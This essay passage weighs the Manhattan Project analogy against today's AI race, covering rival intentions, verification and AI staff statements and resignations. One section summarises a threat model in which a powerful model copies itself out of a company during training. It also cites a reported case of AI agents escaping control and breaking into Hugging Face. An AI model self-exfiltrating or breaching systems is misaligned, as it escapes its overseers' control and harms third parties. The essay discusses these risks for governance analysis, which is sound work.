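*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics often reject such comparisons because AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and it changes very fast. Hatz argues that the comparison can still help in three ways. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for AI. It shows what has failed before, such as the Baruch Plan, a postwar American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw that plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered similar ones.

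This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the argument that because the Allies raced a rival who wasn't racing, the United States is probably doing the same. That argument uses Germany as evidence about China. Hatz also describes how researchers use the comparison without testing whether their lessons are correct, and repeats the warning that there is only one such history to learn from. It is safer to take each part of the wartime argument separately and ask whether it works the same way for AI.

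### A rivalry without a surrender

Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945 permanently ended the threat of a German bomb. The United States is not at war with China, so no surrender will end the threat of Chinese superintelligence in the same way. Even if the United States had excellent evidence that China was not racing to superintelligence, China's leaders could decide to start the following year.

The number of Soviet missile launchers rose from four in mid-1961 to 91 by mid-1963. An American who concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not racing would have been right, but would have needed to check again soon afterwards. The claim that a rival is racing to build superintelligence is therefore unlikely to lapse for good. It may become too weak for a time to justify a crash programme, which is a reason to slow down and keep watching.

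OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all see that the others have strong models, so a company that says its competitors are building AI cannot be wrong in the way Compton was about Germany. Its argument is more doubtful on two other points, whether the world is safer if it comes first and whether the companies could agree to slow down together.

### Companies with products to sell

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to make a weapon, and a bomb is of little use to a country without enemies. AI companies sell chatbots and programming tools, and would go on selling them even if China gave up AI. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives three reasons why people in the industry keep building systems they think might be catastrophic. Some believe the benefits outweigh the risks, and some believe nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. The third reason, that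 someone else will build it anyway and so a responsible company should get there first, is the only one affected by evidence about a rival.

In the test for building to deter, the gain depended entirely on *p*, the chance that the rival would build the weapon. AI also brings benefits that do not depend on *p*, so the argument from lapse is a weak objection to AI development in general. It is much stronger against the claim that companies must build superintelligence at full speed, and accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, because China will get it first if they don't. Chatbots and programming tools do not require that speed. If China is not racing, taking the extra risk needs another justification.

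### A rival that could start quickly

By 1944 Germany was so far behind that even a crash programme could not have produced a bomb before the Allied armies arrived. Chinese companies already have models close to the best American ones, so a Chinese crash programme would start from a much stronger position.

The Soviet Union of 1959 is a closer match for China than wartime Germany is. The Soviets had successfully tested an ICBM more than a year before the United States did. They could have built many, and American analysts assumed they intended to. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence officers now considered what the Soviets intended to do and not just what they could do. Senators demanded to know why the standard had changed. Their suspicion was understandable, since intentions are hard to check and can change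 quickly, but earlier predictions that assumed a crash effort had been even less accurate.

A strong rival makes it more believable that someone else will build superintelligence first, but it also makes it harder to gain a lead long enough for safety work. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that important ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He concludes that developers should not leave safety research until just before they have a powerful system.

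### A system that might escape control

Frisch and Peierls could recommend building a bomb that Britain might never use, because a bomb in storage harms nobody until someone decides to drop it. Advanced AI might be dangerous before anyone decides to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful model could escape human control during training by copying itself to computers outside the company. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* describes a smaller incident with current systems, in which AI agents built by OpenAI reportedly escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

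In late 1944 the Americans could have chosen to finish the bomb and keep it as insurance. In the test for building to deter, *W* was the harm of having the weapon in the world, and most of that harm depended on what governments later did with bombs. A country might not have the same option with superintelligence, because building the system may itself cause part of *W*.

Deterrence also works less well with AI. A threat of retaliation may restrain a government considering an attack, but it cannot restrain an AI whose makers have lost control of it. An American superintelligence could not deter a Chinese accident of this kind, though it might help defend against one if the Americans still controlled it.

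The importance of this difference depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, which nobody knows. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's statement that making such systems safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If making them safe is easy, AI is more like the bomb and the main question is who has it, but if it is very hard, winning the race protects nobody.

### Finding out what a rival is doing

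The Allies settled the question of a German bomb by capturing laboratories. The Americans had no such access to the Soviet Union, but by September 1961 they had good intelligence coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. That was enough to support a firm conclusion about the size of the Soviet missile force, because a large force needs many sites.

Suppose the Americans had an even chance of spotting each Soviet launch complex, independently of the others. The 1959 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 140 launchers. A force of 160 would have needed 20 complexes of eight launchers each, and the Americans should have found about ten. The chance of finding five or fewer would have been only about 2 percent. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some still under construction, so a force of the predicted size was very unlikely.

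This reasoning does not work for a project that occupies one or two data centres. If investigators have an even chance of finding each site and there is only one, they have an even chance of missing the whole project. Even if they found the building, they would still have to learn what its computers were doing.

Belfield suggested several ways to detect a secret crash programme. Leading researchers might stop publishing, and governments might be able to track where computing power is and who is using it. He also suggested watching government spending, but spending has become harder to interpret. In 2022 he put the cost of an AI crash programme at about $84 billion a year, the same share of American GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Microsoft alone planned to spend nearly that much on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, for commercial reasons.

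Many of the researchers Hatz reviews doubt that inspectors could verify an agreement on AI, because software is hard to monitor and the same system can have civilian and military uses. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He argues that inspectors handled similar problems in nuclear arms control, and could do so again if they focused on chips and had the methods ready in time.

A rival's public promise to stop will probably not be enough. Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it did. But the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because, by Belfield's account, its officials assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning these weapons.

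Hastings-Woodhouse considers how the American government should run an AGI project if it took over development from the companies, without saying whether it should. She proposes a Geopolitics Division to track adversaries' actual progress. A separate project, perhaps in one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. Other countries could help with this second project because its work would be less sensitive. She also wants the AGI project's leaders to keep open the option of giving up the race.

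These arrangements would improve on those of 1943, when Groves was responsible both for building the bomb and for judging the German threat. But the Geopolitics Division would still be part of a project whose urgency depended on the division's reports. Hastings-Woodhouse is more careful about danger from the project's own models. She wants a separate team to estimate that danger, because she thinks competition with other countries could distort people's judgement. The same reasoning applies to estimates of the rival.

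She would have the project give up the race if there were strong evidence that it could not build AGI safely. Her summary of situations to plan for includes an adversary developing AGI, but not the discovery that no adversary is trying to. If such a project also adopted Groves's standard of proof, it could easily continue after its original reason had gone.

### What AI staff have done

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

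The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the time of a first-day count, as had 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, according to figures reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The count took the size of each company's staff from LinkedIn.

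Leo Szilard's petition of 1945 had 70 signatures, and Groves held it back until it was too late to matter. The AI staff who signed the statement, by contrast, had their employers' support. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Staff therefore took little risk by signing, and their signatures do not show that they would defy their employers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, complained that the statement understated the danger.

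The signers of Szilard's petition wrote that the threat from Germany was over. The AI staff, by contrast, asked for international tools because they thought the competition was real and no company could safely withdraw on its own. Before their statement appeared, Amodei had again warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, as Willison noted on his blog.

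Other researchers have resigned. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* Daniel Kokotajlo left after losing trust in the company's leaders, and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from voicing his concerns. Tech Digest's *AI researchers quit, warning that 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports two departures in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he said employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI because it was adding advertising to ChatGPT.

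In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he was due to receive his shares. He said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had left Google DeepMind. Engels had moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

These researchers thought the work was too dangerous or objected to how their companies were behaving. None gave Rotblat's reason, that the rival they had feared was not building the technology. In the terms of the test, they were worried about *W*, while Rotblat had changed his mind about *p*. They could also explain themselves in public, which the security officers at Los Alamos had forbidden Rotblat to do.

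Most of the people who compare AI researchers with the atomic scientists are outsiders. Belfield and Stafforini wrote about Rotblat, and Common Dreams argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence scientists have and the responsibility that comes with it. The departing researchers do not mention Rotblat in the statements reported by NDTV, Tech Digest and the Free Press Journal. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", but he was describing the technology, not his own position.
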